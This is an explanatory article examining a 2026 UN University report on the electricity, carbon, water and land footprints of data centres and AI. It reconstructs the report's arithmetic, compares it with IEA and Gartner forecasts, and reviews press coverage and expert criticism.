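# The UN University's 2026 warning about AI's carbon, water and land footprint

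## What did the UN scientists warn of?

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, which are buildings full of servers that store data and do many kinds of computing. Generating electricity for them emits greenhouse gases, uses water and takes up land. On 3 June 2026 the United Nations University Institute for Water, Environment and Health (UNU-INWEH), a research institute in Canada, published an estimate of all three effects. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) warned in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* that data centres could consume 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. The carbon emissions, water use and land use from generating that electricity would also roughly double.

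The scientists also argue that judging AI by its carbon emissions alone will lead to bad choices, because a source of electricity can be good for the climate but bad for rivers or land. By their figures, replacing coal with bioenergy (power from crops and other plant matter) cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 72% on average, but bioenergy has more than 30 times the water footprint of coal and 100 times its land footprint. They also say that people who live near data centres, mines and waste sites bear burdens while much of the benefit goes elsewhere. They doubt that more efficient AI will solve the problem, since people tend to use more computing when it gets cheaper.

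In the press release, Kaveh Madani, the institute's director, called for responsible use of AI and said the report was "not a case against artificial intelligence". The scientists do not ask anyone to stop building AI. The full release is on the website of UNRIC, a UN information centre, as *UN Scientists* (2026).

### Who wrote the report, and what standing does it have?

The six authors are Miriam Aczel, Sanaz Chamanara, Mir Matin, Aria Farsi, Tshilidzi Marwala and Kaveh Madani. Aczel, a researcher at the institute, is the lead author, and Madani led the investigation. Marwala is a UN under-secretary-general and the rector of the United Nations University, the institute's parent organization.

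UNU-INWEH is one of 13 institutions that make up the United Nations University, the academic arm of the UN. It was created in 1996 through an agreement with the Canadian government, and Canada still hosts it and helps fund it. According to the report's disclaimer, the institute operates independently, and its publications do not necessarily reflect the views of Canada or any other government or donor.

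The report is a research institute's study, though many newspapers shortened the source to "the UN". Member states did not vote on it, as they would on a resolution, and government delegates did not negotiate its wording, as they do with the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Aczel and colleagues credit two contributors and mention no outside reviewers, so readers have to judge the study by its sources and arithmetic.

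### The terms behind the numbers

Data centres handle video streaming, online shopping and file storage, as they did before the current AI boom. "AI workloads" are the part of their computing that trains or runs AI models. Aczel and colleagues estimate that these workloads used about a fifth of data centres' electricity in 2025 and, on some projections, will use 40% in 2030. Most of the confusion in the press coverage comes from overlooking that AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use.

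Training is the computation that builds a model, and it takes weeks or months before release. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time somebody uses it, for instance to answer a question in ChatGPT. A single answer uses far less electricity than a training run, but people send ChatGPT around 2.5 billion prompts a day, and the UN scientists attribute 80 to 90% of AI's total energy use to inference.

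The basic unit of electrical energy here is the watt-hour (Wh). Generating one typical AI image uses about 2.9 Wh, according to the UN scientists, which is about what a 10-watt LED bulb uses in 17 minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on most household bills, is 1,000 Wh. A terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for whole countries, is a billion kWh. In 2025, France consumed 468 TWh and Saudi Arabia 422 TWh.

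A footprint is the amount of emissions, water or land, anywhere in the world, that an analyst attributes to an activity. Carbon footprints are usually measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale according to how much they warm the planet. The land footprint of electricity includes the land used for power plants, reservoirs, fuel extraction and energy crops. This land is distinct from the data centre's own site and is usually elsewhere.

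Water withdrawal means taking water from a river, lake or aquifer, whether or not some of it goes back. Consumption means the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A power station that pumps river water past its condensers and returns nearly all of it withdraws a lot of water but consumes little. Direct use is water that cools the data centre itself, and indirect use is water that power producers need to generate its electricity. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that operators return some of the water they withdraw, but they never define their "water footprint" in terms of withdrawal or consumption.

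### The headline figures

These are the totals that the institute put before the public:

| All data centres worldwide | 2025 (estimate) | 2030 (projection) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Carbon footprint | 189 million tonnes CO2e | 399 million tonnes CO2e |
| Water footprint | about 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres |
| Land footprint | 6,900 km² | over 14,500 km² |

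Every row covers all data centre activity, not only AI. The rows all rise by a factor of about 2.1 because the authors calculate the three footprints from the electricity total. If the electricity projection is wrong, the carbon, water and land figures will be wrong in the same proportion. The 2030 figures assume that current trends continue.

Aczel and colleagues compare data centres' electricity consumption with that of countries. Data centres would have ranked 11th in the world in 2025, just behind France, and would rank 6th in 2030, with almost 3% of the world's electricity. For water, the

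 comparison is with Sub-Saharan Africa, where 9.3 trillion litres would meet the minimum domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people for a year, based on a low minimum of about 20 litres per person per day.

The authors quantify only the footprint of electricity, and discuss other kinds of damage without adding them to the totals. They write that data centres sometimes withdraw millions of litres of water a day for direct cooling, and cite a Google site in Mesa, Arizona, with a permit for 5.5 million cubic metres a year. But they give no worldwide figure, and in their final chapter they list "direct cooling practices" among the impacts beyond those they quantified. They also write that servers, batteries and AI chips require lithium, cobalt and rare earths, whose extraction can deplete and pollute water, but they don't estimate how much of this damage AI causes.

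The scientists estimate that AI infrastructure will produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. They cite no source for this figure and do not explain how it was calculated, so it deserves less weight than the figures in the table. The table omits some of AI's harms, and the report provides no way to judge how large they are.

### How the institute and the press told the story

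United Nations University's press release, *Rising Emissions, Depleting Water and Vanishing Land* (2026), came out on the same day as the report but had a more alarming title, which goes on to claim that AI "Is Threatening Natural Resources for Billions". The report does not estimate how many people will lose water, land or power because of AI. It uses the 1.3 billion people of Sub-Saharan Africa to illustrate volume, as it does elsewhere with Olympic swimming pools. Few of the data centres are near them; according to the report, Africa has almost no specialised AI facilities.

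Madani told Reuters that AI would not "run out" of water or electricity worldwide, but that badly planned data centres could collide with existing pressures in specific places (Stanway, 2026, *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*). This claim is narrower than the title of the release, and the report's evidence fits it better.

The release also did not consistently distinguish AI from data centres. Its opening sentence correctly gives 945 TWh as the consumption of "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence". But in the subheading, as UNRIC reproduced it, the press office wrote that "AI's water use" would match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030, and that AI's power use would be triple that of 650 million people. Both comparisons use the totals for all data centres. For AI alone, Aczel and colleagues project 3.7 trillion litres of water and 378 TWh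 of electricity in 2030. That is enough water to meet the minimum needs of a little over 500 million people, and only slightly more electricity than is now used by Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria combined, the three countries behind the figure of 650 million.

The institute's own press office made the substitution, and the UN's news service repeated it a day later. *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* (2026), Global Issues' reprint of the news service's story, again measures "AI-related water consumption" by the needs of 1.3 billion people.

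The most striking version of the warning was that AI could use more water than humanity drinks. It comes from an opinion article for The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. Live Science ran the article as Turnbull-McRae's *AI could consume up 3% of world's electricity the UN warns* (2026), while ScienceAlert put the water claim in its headline, *AI Could Soon Use More Water Than Humanity Drinks, UN Report Warns* (2026).

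If 8.1 billion people drink about two litres a day each, they drink some 5.9 trillion litres a year. The institute projects that all data centres will use 9.3 trillion litres in 2030, of which AI will account for 3.7 trillion. On these projections, the headline is true of data centres as a whole but not of AI alone. The 3% in the Live Science headline also covers all data centres, and the figure for AI alone would be a little over 1%.

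In the article itself, ScienceAlert also wrongly reported that AI would deplete this water "for cooling". The 9.3 trillion litres are the water footprint of the electricity, and the figure excludes direct cooling at data centres.

People also use far more water for washing, cooking and irrigating crops than for drinking, so the comparison makes a large number sound larger. In Australia, SBS's *'Hidden costs'* (2026) left the word "drinking" out of its headline, which said AI data centres were "set to consume more water than every person on Earth by 2030", though the story itself included the word. The story also described data centres as occupying as much land as Northern Ireland, though nearly all of that area is used to produce their electricity, and misstated the projection for electronic waste as 2.5 tonnes instead of 2.5 million tonnes.

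SBS was one of the few outlets to quote a doubter. Walayat Hussain, an associate professor at the Australian Catholic University, accepted that AI was adding to demand, sometimes sharply, but said it was "not scientifically accurate" to put the whole burden of digital infrastructure on AI. The report's own figures support him, as about four-fifths of the electricity data centres used in 2025 went to work other than AI.

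Specialist outlets also made mistakes. Chua (2026) wrote in the Physics World article *AI data centres’ electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* that day-to-day search queries account for 80 to 90% of data centres' energy costs. The UN University report's figure is the share of AI's energy used for inference of every kind. If AI used a fifth of data centres' electricity in 2025, inference used about 16 to 18% of the data centres' total.

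The problem with TechRadar's *'Some places carry the costs and other places capture the benefits'* is its tone. The title includes a real quotation from Matin, who was talking about communities near data centres that may not be the ones using the AI. The headline writer added that the UN was warning of AI stripping natural resources "in exchange for making the rich richer". Aczel and colleagues write at some length about inequality between countries, but they don't make that accusation.

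The institute returned to the subject on 4 September 2026 with a policy brief, led by Renee Obringer, on planning electricity grids for a changing climate. The United Nations University's announcement, *Electrical Grids Planned on Outdated Climate Data Face Physical and Fiscal Risk*, describes AI as both a major new pressure on the grid and one of the most promising tools for making it resilient.

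## How does the report turn electricity into carbon, water and land?

Aczel and colleagues did not measure emissions, water or land at any power station. They took estimates of electricity use and multiplied them by the average footprint of a unit of electricity:

footprint = electricity used × footprint intensity

Footprint intensity is the carbon, water or land that an analyst attributes to one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A grid's intensity is the average of its energy sources' intensities, weighted by how much electricity each source supplies. Suppose that coal emits 820 grams of CO2e per kWh and wind 11 grams, and that a grid gets half its electricity from each. Its carbon intensity is then 0.5 × 820 + 0.5 × 11, or about 416 grams per kWh. Water and land intensities are calculated the same way, in litres and square centimetres per kWh.

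To estimate the footprint of AI use, the report multiplies the energy per query by the number of queries and by the footprint of the grid. This is the same formula, with total electricity calculated from individual requests.

### The averages behind the totals

Dividing the report's carbon, water and land totals by its electricity figures shows that Aczel and colleagues used global averages of about 422 grams of CO2e, 9.9 litres of water and 153 cm² of land per kWh. Other numbers in the report are consistent with these averages. It puts Switzerland's electricity at 37 grams per kWh, about 91% below the global average, which implies an average close to 422 grams. A caption lists one AI image at 2.9 Wh, 1.22 grams of CO2e and 28.6 millilitres of water, which works out at 421 grams and 9.86 litres per kWh.

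With these averages, anyone can rebuild the projections for 2030 from the 945 TWh (945 billion kWh) of electricity:

- Carbon: 945 billion kWh × 422 g = 399 trillion g, or 399 million tonnes.
- Water: 945 billion kWh × 9.86 litres = 9.32 trillion litres.
- Land: 945 billion kWh × 153 cm² = 145 trillion cm², or about 14,500 km² (a square kilometre is 10 billion cm²).

The figures for 2025 fit slightly less well. At 9.86 litres per kWh, 448 TWh has a water footprint of 4.4 trillion litres, but the report gives 4.5 trillion. It also gives the number of people whose needs this water would meet as "over 600 million" in one passage and "over 620 million" in another. The land figure for AI alone in 2030 implies 152 cm² per kWh instead of 153. These differences are 1 or 2%, probably from rounding at different stages, and don't affect the argument.

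The report uses the same average footprints per kWh for 2025 and 2030, so it assumes, without saying so, that the world's electricity will be no cleaner in 2030 than it is now. If wind and solar power keep growing faster than coal and gas, the carbon figure for 2030 is too high for that amount of electricity. A separate estimate by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, allowed for more renewable energy. According to a notice on idw, a German science news service, the institute expects data centres to emit 355 million tonnes in 2030, up from 212 million in 2023. That is 11% less than the report projects, though some of the gap may come from different assumptions about electricity demand.

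### Where do the intensities come from?

Aczel and colleagues cite six works, published between 2015 and 2023, for their global intensities. Madani, the institute's director, wrote or co-wrote all six. The citations therefore do not provide an independent check, although it is normal to build on one's own research and most of these works appeared in scientific journals.

The best place to see how the researchers get a value for each energy source is a study from 2019. In it, Ristic, Mahlooji and colleagues, in *The relative aggregate footprint of electricity generation technologies in the European Union*, compared 11 ways of generating electricity by cost, carbon, water and land. They made no measurements of their own. They took most of their carbon values from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, most of their water values from a 2015 study by Mekonnen and colleagues, and all their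 land values from a 2009 study by McDonald and colleagues. These are some of their values, converted to the units used here:

| Source | Carbon, g CO2e/kWh: central value (range) | Water, litres/kWh | Land, cm²/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 820 (740–910) | 0.3–7.6 | 0.8–5.7 |
| Natural gas | 490 (410–650) | 0.3–4.5 | 6.2 |
| Nuclear | 12 (3.7–110) | 0.06–5.2 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Hydropower | 24 (1–2,200) | 1.1–3,060 | 5.4–31 |
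| Solar panels | 48 (18–180) | 0.02–1.1 | 7–18 |
| Onshore wind | 11 (7–56) | 0.001–0.004 | 22–26 |
| Biomass | 230 (130–420) | 72–230 | 144–218 |

Some of the ranges are very wide. The highest water value for hydropower is more than 2,800 times the lowest, and because hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity, this range strongly affects the global average. Using the lowest value for every source gives the world's electricity a water footprint of about 2 litres per kWh, while using the highest values gives over 400 litres. The 9.9-litre figure is within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any other figure would be too.

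Ristic and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by ranking the technologies 100,000 times, each time drawing new values at random from the ranges. They combined the results of five ranking methods into a score from 0 to 100. Nuclear and geothermal power scored well, while biomass, oil and large hydropower scored poorly. They warned that the scores would "almost certainly change" with different data. The 2026 report gives each global footprint as a single number without a range.

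The report's carbon averages seem to come from the 2019 values. Going from coal at 820 grams to biomass at 230 is a cut of 72%, the same figure that Aczel and colleagues give for replacing coal with bioenergy. Their claim that bioenergy has more than 30 times the water footprint of coal also fits the 2019 values, since the middle of the biomass range is about 38 times the middle of the coal range.

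The report's land totals use an average of 153 cm² per kWh, which doesn't match the values in the table. Every source except biomass needs 31 cm² per kWh or less. Even with every source at the top of its range, biomass would have to supply about two-thirds of the world's electricity to bring the average to 153, and it supplies only a few per cent. With the sources' real shares in 2024 and the highest land values, the average is about 17 cm² per kWh, a ninth of the report's figure. Aczel and colleagues also say that electricity in the United Kingdom has more than four times the average land footprint, which would be over 600 cm² per kWh. No mix of the sources in the table could reach that, because the highest value for any of them is 218.

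The land values must therefore come from one of the other works or from inputs revised since. The report does not specify which, and it has no appendix listing the intensity of each source, so land is the hardest of the three footprints to trace.

*The overlooked environmental footprint of increasing Internet use* (Obringer, Rachunok and colleagues, 2021) is a more likely model for the land figure. This short article estimated that storing and transmitting data emitted 97 million tonnes of CO2e a year and had a land footprint of about 3,400 km², or 35 km² per million tonnes. The ratio in the 2026 report is 36 or 37, so the two sets of intensities are probably related.

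Obringer and colleagues described their method as a simple way to make rough estimates. They reported ranges of 28 to 63 grams of CO2e, 0.1 to 35 litres of water and 0.7 to 20 cm² of land per gigabyte of data, and used the medians for their totals. The top of the water range is about 40 times the median. They attributed the wide ranges mainly to differences in how countries generate electricity and how efficiently they do it. Unlike the 2026 report, their article came with a file of all the inputs and assumptions. They also called for better data and more detailed estimates.

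The other cited works apply similar thinking to other subjects. Mahlooji and colleagues (2020) studied the footprint of electricity in the Middle East and North Africa, and Ristic, Madani and Makuch (2015) studied the water footprint of data centres. Chamanara and Madani (2023), in *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Cryptocurrency*, estimated the carbon, water and land footprints of bitcoin mining worldwide. The UN University's institute also published that report, and the AI report is in many ways its successor. The sixth work is a companion paper to the bitcoin report, published in the journal *Earth's Future*. The American Geophysical Union, which publishes the journal, said in its notice *Bitcoin mining has “very worrying” impacts on land and water* that the report's peer-reviewed data came from the paper, but that the report also included data the journal had not reviewed.

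### What did outside experts think?

The Science Media Center Germany, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, asked eight researchers to assess the report and released their statements on 3 June 2026. Glismann (2026) summarised the statements for the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Gut gemeint, schlecht gerechnet* ("well meant, badly calculated"). The researchers thought the report was a useful introduction to an important subject, but they found it superficial and sometimes oversimplified, and its methods hard to follow. They would have liked comparisons with other sectors of the economy and thought the proposed solutions put too much weight on individual users' habits.

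Three of the eight are hydrologists: Martina Flörke of Ruhr University Bochum, Petra Döll of Goethe University Frankfurt and Thorsten Wagener of the University of Potsdam. Flörke complained that the report does not make clear where its water footprint data come from. Her criticism is fair, since the report cites the same six works for all three footprints and never states the water value used for each source. The hydrologists also object that the report blurs the difference between withdrawing and consuming water.

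Jens Gröger of the Öko-Institut said the projected doubling of carbon emissions by 2030 rests on sound data from the International Energy Agency, but he was much more critical of the figures for single AI requests.

Researchers in Spain were more favourable. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI*, Verónica Bolón-Canedo, an AI researcher at the University of A Coruña, called the report "a solid piece of work" and praised it for looking beyond carbon. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid found it very comprehensive. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre welcomed the attempt to put numbers on the problem. But he said the projections depend on critical assumptions, such as AI's share of data centres' consumption and future efficiency gains, and that readers should not treat them as "absolute truths".

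The Spanish researchers mostly praised the report's scope, while the German researchers mostly criticised its data and methods. These views are compatible, and the difficulty of tracing the land figure suggests that the German criticism is at least partly justified.

Because comparisons are missing, readers also can't tell whether 399 million tonnes is a lot. Wolfgang Maaß, a computer scientist, said in an article from Saarland University (2026) that the energy consumption of AI data centres was real and growing, but "not currently the dominant climate issue".

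### Did the authors use an old energy mix?

David Kappel of Bielefeld University, another of the eight, made the most specific objection to the intensities. According to Glismann, he said the report relied on outdated 2015 figures for the energy mix, the shares of electricity that come from coal, gas, wind and other sources. This would matter because solar power grew from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 7% in 2024.

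The report's chart of the world's electricity supply in 2025 seems to contradict him, but it does not settle the question. The chart uses data that Ember, an energy think tank, published in 2026, and Aczel and colleagues also cite Ember when they rank data centres among countries. For the intensities, they cite the six older works instead, and they never say which year's energy mix went into the averages. They could have calculated the footprints with older data than the chart uses.

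The report's carbon average, 422 grams per kWh, provides a better test. In 2015, coal supplied about 39% of the world's electricity and gas about 23%. With the central values from the 2019 study, coal and gas alone would give 432 grams per kWh, and the other sources would bring the total to about 475. In 2024, coal supplied about 34% and gas about 22%. The same calculation then gives 387 grams for coal and gas, and about 420 for all sources.

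The global carbon figure seems to be based on a recent energy mix. The report could instead have combined an older mix with lower values for coal or gas, but it seems to have used the central value for coal, as the 72% figure for bioenergy shows.

The report also appears to use updated figures for individual countries. In 2021, Obringer and colleagues put the carbon footprint of handling data in Brazil at 68% below the world median and the water footprint of transmitting it at 218% above. In the new report, Brazil's electricity is 77% below the global average for carbon and 191% above it for water. The comparison is loose because one study used medians and the other averages, but figures copied from the 2021 study would probably match more closely.

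Glismann gives Kappel's objection in only one sentence, and Kappel may have had a particular chart or country in mind. There appears to be no public reply, though publishing the report's inputs could provide one. Even if Kappel is right about the global average, using the 2015 electricity mix instead of the 2024 mix would raise the carbon footprint by only about 13%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about water and land.

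Kappel also complained that the report does not discuss solar panels, even though they do well on most measures. The values Ristic and colleagues collected support his point. Solar panels have a far smaller carbon footprint than coal or gas, use little water, and need about a tenth of the land that biomass does. Bioenergy, which Aczel and colleagues used to illustrate trade-offs, is the most extreme case in the table.

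### How do litres become people, and tonnes become trees?

The comparison with Sub-Saharan Africa's water needs is based on the minimum of 20 litres per person per day, or 7,300 litres a year. Dividing 9.32 trillion litres by 7,300 gives 1.28 billion people, close to the region's population.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 20 litres per person a day. At 50 litres, the same water would supply about 510 million people, and at 100 litres about 255 million. The World Health Organization associates about 20 litres a day with basic access to water, 50 with intermediate access and 100 or more with the best level of service. The report usually specifies minimum needs, but its executive summary refers only to "the annual domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion residents", so someone who reads only the summary will think of a normal household supply.

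Wagener and Flörke both doubted that the comparison was useful. Wagener would rather compare data centres with other industrial water users in the same area. Helen Rutter, a hydrogeologist at the research company Lincoln Agritech, was more sympathetic. She said in Science Media Centre New Zealand's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030* that such comparisons give a sense of how much water is involved, but not of the local impact, which has to be assessed for each project. That seems right. Water that evaporates from a reservoir in Brazil was never available to a household in Nigeria, so the comparison can't show whether anyone has lost water.

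The report compares data centres' electricity use with household use in Sub-Saharan Africa, which it puts at 130 kWh per person per year, about enough to keep a 15-watt bulb lit all year. Dividing the data centres' 945 billion kWh by 130, and then by the region's 1.3 billion people, gives about 5.6 years of household electricity for the region, which the report rounds to 5.5. The number is large partly because data centres use so much electricity and partly because people in the region have so little.

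The same amount of electricity can look large or small depending on the comparison. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT uses 383 GWh a year (a gigawatt-hour is a million kWh), enough for the homes of nearly 3 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, told Science Media Centre New Zealand that this was less than a tenth of the annual output of either Huntly or Manapouri, two New Zealand power stations that are not especially big by international standards. He took the projection for AI as a whole more seriously. He estimated that meeting it would require about 45,000 megawatts of extra generating capacity worldwide, around 40 times Huntly's, but added that this was only about 15% of the solar capacity China installed in the previous year.

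The report converts carbon emissions into the number of tree seedlings needed to absorb them, using a calculator from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its totals imply that one seedling, planted in a city and grown for ten years, absorbs about 60 kg of CO2. Offsetting the 399 million tonnes projected for 2030 would therefore take about 6.7 billion seedlings, which the report describes as about twice the number of trees in the United Kingdom. That comparison covers only the number of trees, not the carbon they absorb, because most trees in the UK are not ten-year-old seedlings. The seedlings would also need a decade to absorb a single year's emissions, and if data centres emitted as much in 2031, another 6.7 billion would have to be planted.

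## How much electricity do data centres use, and how much of it is for AI?

The carbon, water and land totals are all based on two electricity figures, 448 TWh for 2025 and 945 TWh for 2030. Aczel and colleagues took the first from Gartner (2025), an American company that sells technology research to businesses, and the second from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

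The agency's first report on AI and energy, published in April 2025, estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and would use about 945 TWh in 2030. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that the 2024 figure was about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that data centres' consumption had been growing by 12% a year for five years. In November 2025, Gartner forecast that they would use 448 TWh that year and 980 TWh in 2030.

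Aczel and colleagues put the agency's 415 TWh for 2024 next to Gartner's 448 TWh for 2025, which makes it look as if consumption grew by 8%. But Gartner estimated growth of 16%, from a lower figure for 2024 (about 386 TWh, judging by the growth rate). The agency has since estimated growth of 17%, which brings its figure for 2025 to 485 TWh.

The claim that consumption will double has the same flaw, because its starting figure comes from one organisation and its final figure from the other. This makes little difference here, since consumption rises by a factor of 2.1 in the UN University report, 2.2 in Gartner's forecast and just under 2 in the agency's latest forecast. But if the agency's figure for 2025 is right, the report's carbon, water and land footprints for that year should all be about 8% larger.

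### How do analysts arrive at a total?

Nobody meters the total electricity use of the world's data centres, and company reports cover only some of them. According to Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026), Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of all data centres' electricity use. The IEA had to work out Amazon's share from water figures.

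The agency therefore starts with hardware. Market researchers track how many servers manufacturers ship each year, and PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported that the agency treats these shipments as a "key input". In simplified form, the calculation is:

electricity = servers in operation × maximum power per server × utilisation × hours × overhead

The number of servers in operation is the number shipped minus the number retired. Utilisation is the average share of its maximum power that a server draws. Overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. If a data centre uses 1.3 kWh for every 1 kWh that reaches the servers, the overhead factor is 1.3.

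Spencer and Singh expect operators to be adding about 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030. Running at full power all year (8,760 hours), those servers would use 175 TWh before overhead. With an overhead factor of 1.3, they would use about 137 TWh at 60% utilisation and about 182 TWh at 80%. These utilisation rates are only illustrative, but going from 60% to 80% raises the estimate by a third, and few outsiders can check the actual rate.

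Gartner (2026) put data centres' worldwide power demand at 104 gigawatts in 2025 and their electricity consumption at 447 TWh. At a constant 104 gigawatts, they would have used 911 TWh over the year, so their average load was about 49% of the stated power. As a rough guide, multiplying the total gigawatts in developers' announcements by the hours in a year therefore gives about twice the likely consumption, even if the developers build everything.

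Companies won't build every data centre they propose. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, to the grid grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Spencer and Singh warn that such queues are a poor guide to future consumption.

Because so much is uncertain, the agency's 2025 report had four scenarios. The figure of 945 TWh for 2030 comes from the central one, the Base Case. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and suppliers overcome their bottlenecks, so consumption triples by 2030, to around 1,250 TWh. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI as the Base Case but more efficient hardware and software. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, and money and grid connections are harder to get. By 2035, consumption is about 700 TWh in the Headwinds Case, 970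 in the High Efficiency Case, 1,200 in the Base Case and more than 1,700 in the Lift-Off Case.

Aczel and colleagues give only the central figure and say it applies "if current trends hold". That description is loose, because the Base Case already allows for equipment shortages and slow grid connections.

### Earlier forecasts that went wrong

Forecasters have been wrong about data centres' electricity use for more than 25 years, usually by guessing too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy could be using half of America's electricity within a decade. By 2010 data centres were using about 2% of the country's electricity, according to the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Huber and Mills were also counting computers in homes and offices, but those used far too little electricity to account for the difference.

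In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that American data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 TWh a year by 2011. Koomey later found that their electricity use rose by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010, after doubling in the previous five years. This was partly because of the recession, and partly because companies needed fewer servers than forecasters had assumed after adopting virtualisation, software that lets one machine do the work of several.

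Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in Science in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by about 6%. Firms had moved their work from small, wasteful server rooms to large cloud data centres. Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler had not expected such large savings in their 2015 projections. In their middle scenario, data centres use nearly 3,000 TWh in 2030, about three times what the IEA now expects.

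The IEA made a similar mistake in January 2024, when it warned that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency mining could together use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. That was the top of its range, but it was the figure that news outlets reported. Gartner now expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026. Cryptocurrency mining would have to use over 400 TWh to bring the total to 1,000 TWh, but the IEA estimated that mining used about 110 TWh in 2022.

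But some forecasts have been too low. In 2016, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected American data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020, only slightly more than in 2014. The laboratory later estimated that data centres had passed that level by 2018 and reached 176 TWh in 2023, largely because of servers built for AI.

The forecasts that were too high mostly extrapolated the growth of computing and underestimated efficiency gains, while the Berkeley researchers extrapolated those gains and did not foresee the AI boom. Counting servers partly guards against both errors, because chip makers plan production a few years ahead. The agency's shipment projections cover about five years, so 2030 is near the limit of how far this method can forecast.

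### Does 945 TWh now look high or low?

The IEA's projections of data centres' electricity use have barely changed. Its central projection for 2030 is now 950 TWh, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the 2026 report. An analyst who reviewed the 2025 report while at the US State Department notes in *The IEA Weighs in* that the main revision was to the Lift-Off Case, which the agency scaled back for the next few years.

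In June 2026 Gartner raised its forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 from 980 TWh to more than 1,200 TWh, an increase of over a fifth in less than seven months. It left its 2025 figure almost unchanged, at 447 TWh, and expects 565 TWh in 2026 and 702 TWh in 2027.

Data centres' electricity consumption has to grow by about 14% a year to get from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. It grew by 17% in 2025, and at that pace it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030. Gartner's new forecast requires growth of about 22% a year. If Gartner is right about 2027, growth would then have to drop to about 10% a year for the total to be 945 TWh in 2030.

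The 17% figure comes partly from the agency's model, because the big technology companies had not yet published their 2025 electricity use when Spencer and Singh's team wrote the report. It is therefore weaker evidence than "measured growth" suggests, though Gartner's estimate for the same year is close to it.

Supply shortages and slow grid connections give the agency good reason not to raise its projection. AI chips need special fast memory, and Spencer and Singh expect a shortage of it until at least late 2027, because a new factory takes about two years to start production. Until then, they report, manufacturers can make enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year, which is roughly what the Base Case already assumes. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take around five, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten years.

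Money could also run short. The leading data centre companies plan to invest about $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. This will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing more, and lenders may become less willing to lend if AI doesn't earn enough. The agency thinks consumption could be higher than it projects after 2030, as the shortages ease.

There was also an energy crisis in 2026, when the conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) reported that the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook, published in November, had changed little despite the crisis. That finding is about the whole energy system, so we can infer little from it about data centres.

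On this evidence, 945 TWh is still a reasonable central estimate, but it is more likely to be too low than too high. It is now at the low end of the main forecasts, and electricity use has grown faster than needed to reach it. Gartner's forecast of 1,200 TWh is also somewhat doubtful, because the firm expected 980 TWh the previous autumn. A collapse in AI investment could still make both forecasts too high.

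### How much of the electricity is for AI?

Aczel and colleagues estimate that AI used about 93 TWh in 2025, around 20% of data centres' electricity. For 2030 they multiply 945 TWh by 40%, a share that they attribute to "some projections", and get 378 TWh. Other estimates are higher, partly because they count different things:

| Estimate | AI in 2025 | AI in 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
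| Aczel and colleagues | 93 TWh (about 20%) | 378 TWh (40%) | "AI workloads" |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 93 TWh (21%) | 432 TWh (44%) | servers designed for AI |
| Spencer and Singh | about 140–155 TWh (about 30%) | about 465 TWh (49%) | whole data centres focused on AI |

The 93 TWh figure is Gartner's, and it excludes cooling. This became clear in June 2026, when Gartner published a breakdown for 2025: 193 TWh for conventional servers, 95 TWh for AI servers and 159 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure. If AI's share of the infrastructure electricity is the same as its share of the server electricity, AI used about 147 TWh in total, or a third of all the electricity data centres used.

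The agency's figures give nearly the same result. It expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than triple their 2025 consumption, which must therefore have been a little under 155 TWh. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation by an IEA analyst (Kauf, 2026), showed the consumption of conventional data centres growing by 40% over the same period, which implies that AI-focused ones used about 140 TWh in 2025.

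AI's share in 2025 was therefore probably closer to 30% than to 20%, and the UN scientists seem to have understated it. No estimate separates AI from other computing exactly, because some AI runs on ordinary servers and data centres built for AI can also do other work.

AI accounts for most of the expected doubling in data centres' electricity use, but for a much smaller share of the total. It makes up 57% of the increase between 2025 and 2030 in the UN University report, 64% in Gartner's forecast of November 2025 and about two-thirds in the agency's. Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, overtaking conventional servers for the first time. According to Kauf, the projected growth depends on newer uses such as AI agents, since simple text answers need very little electricity.

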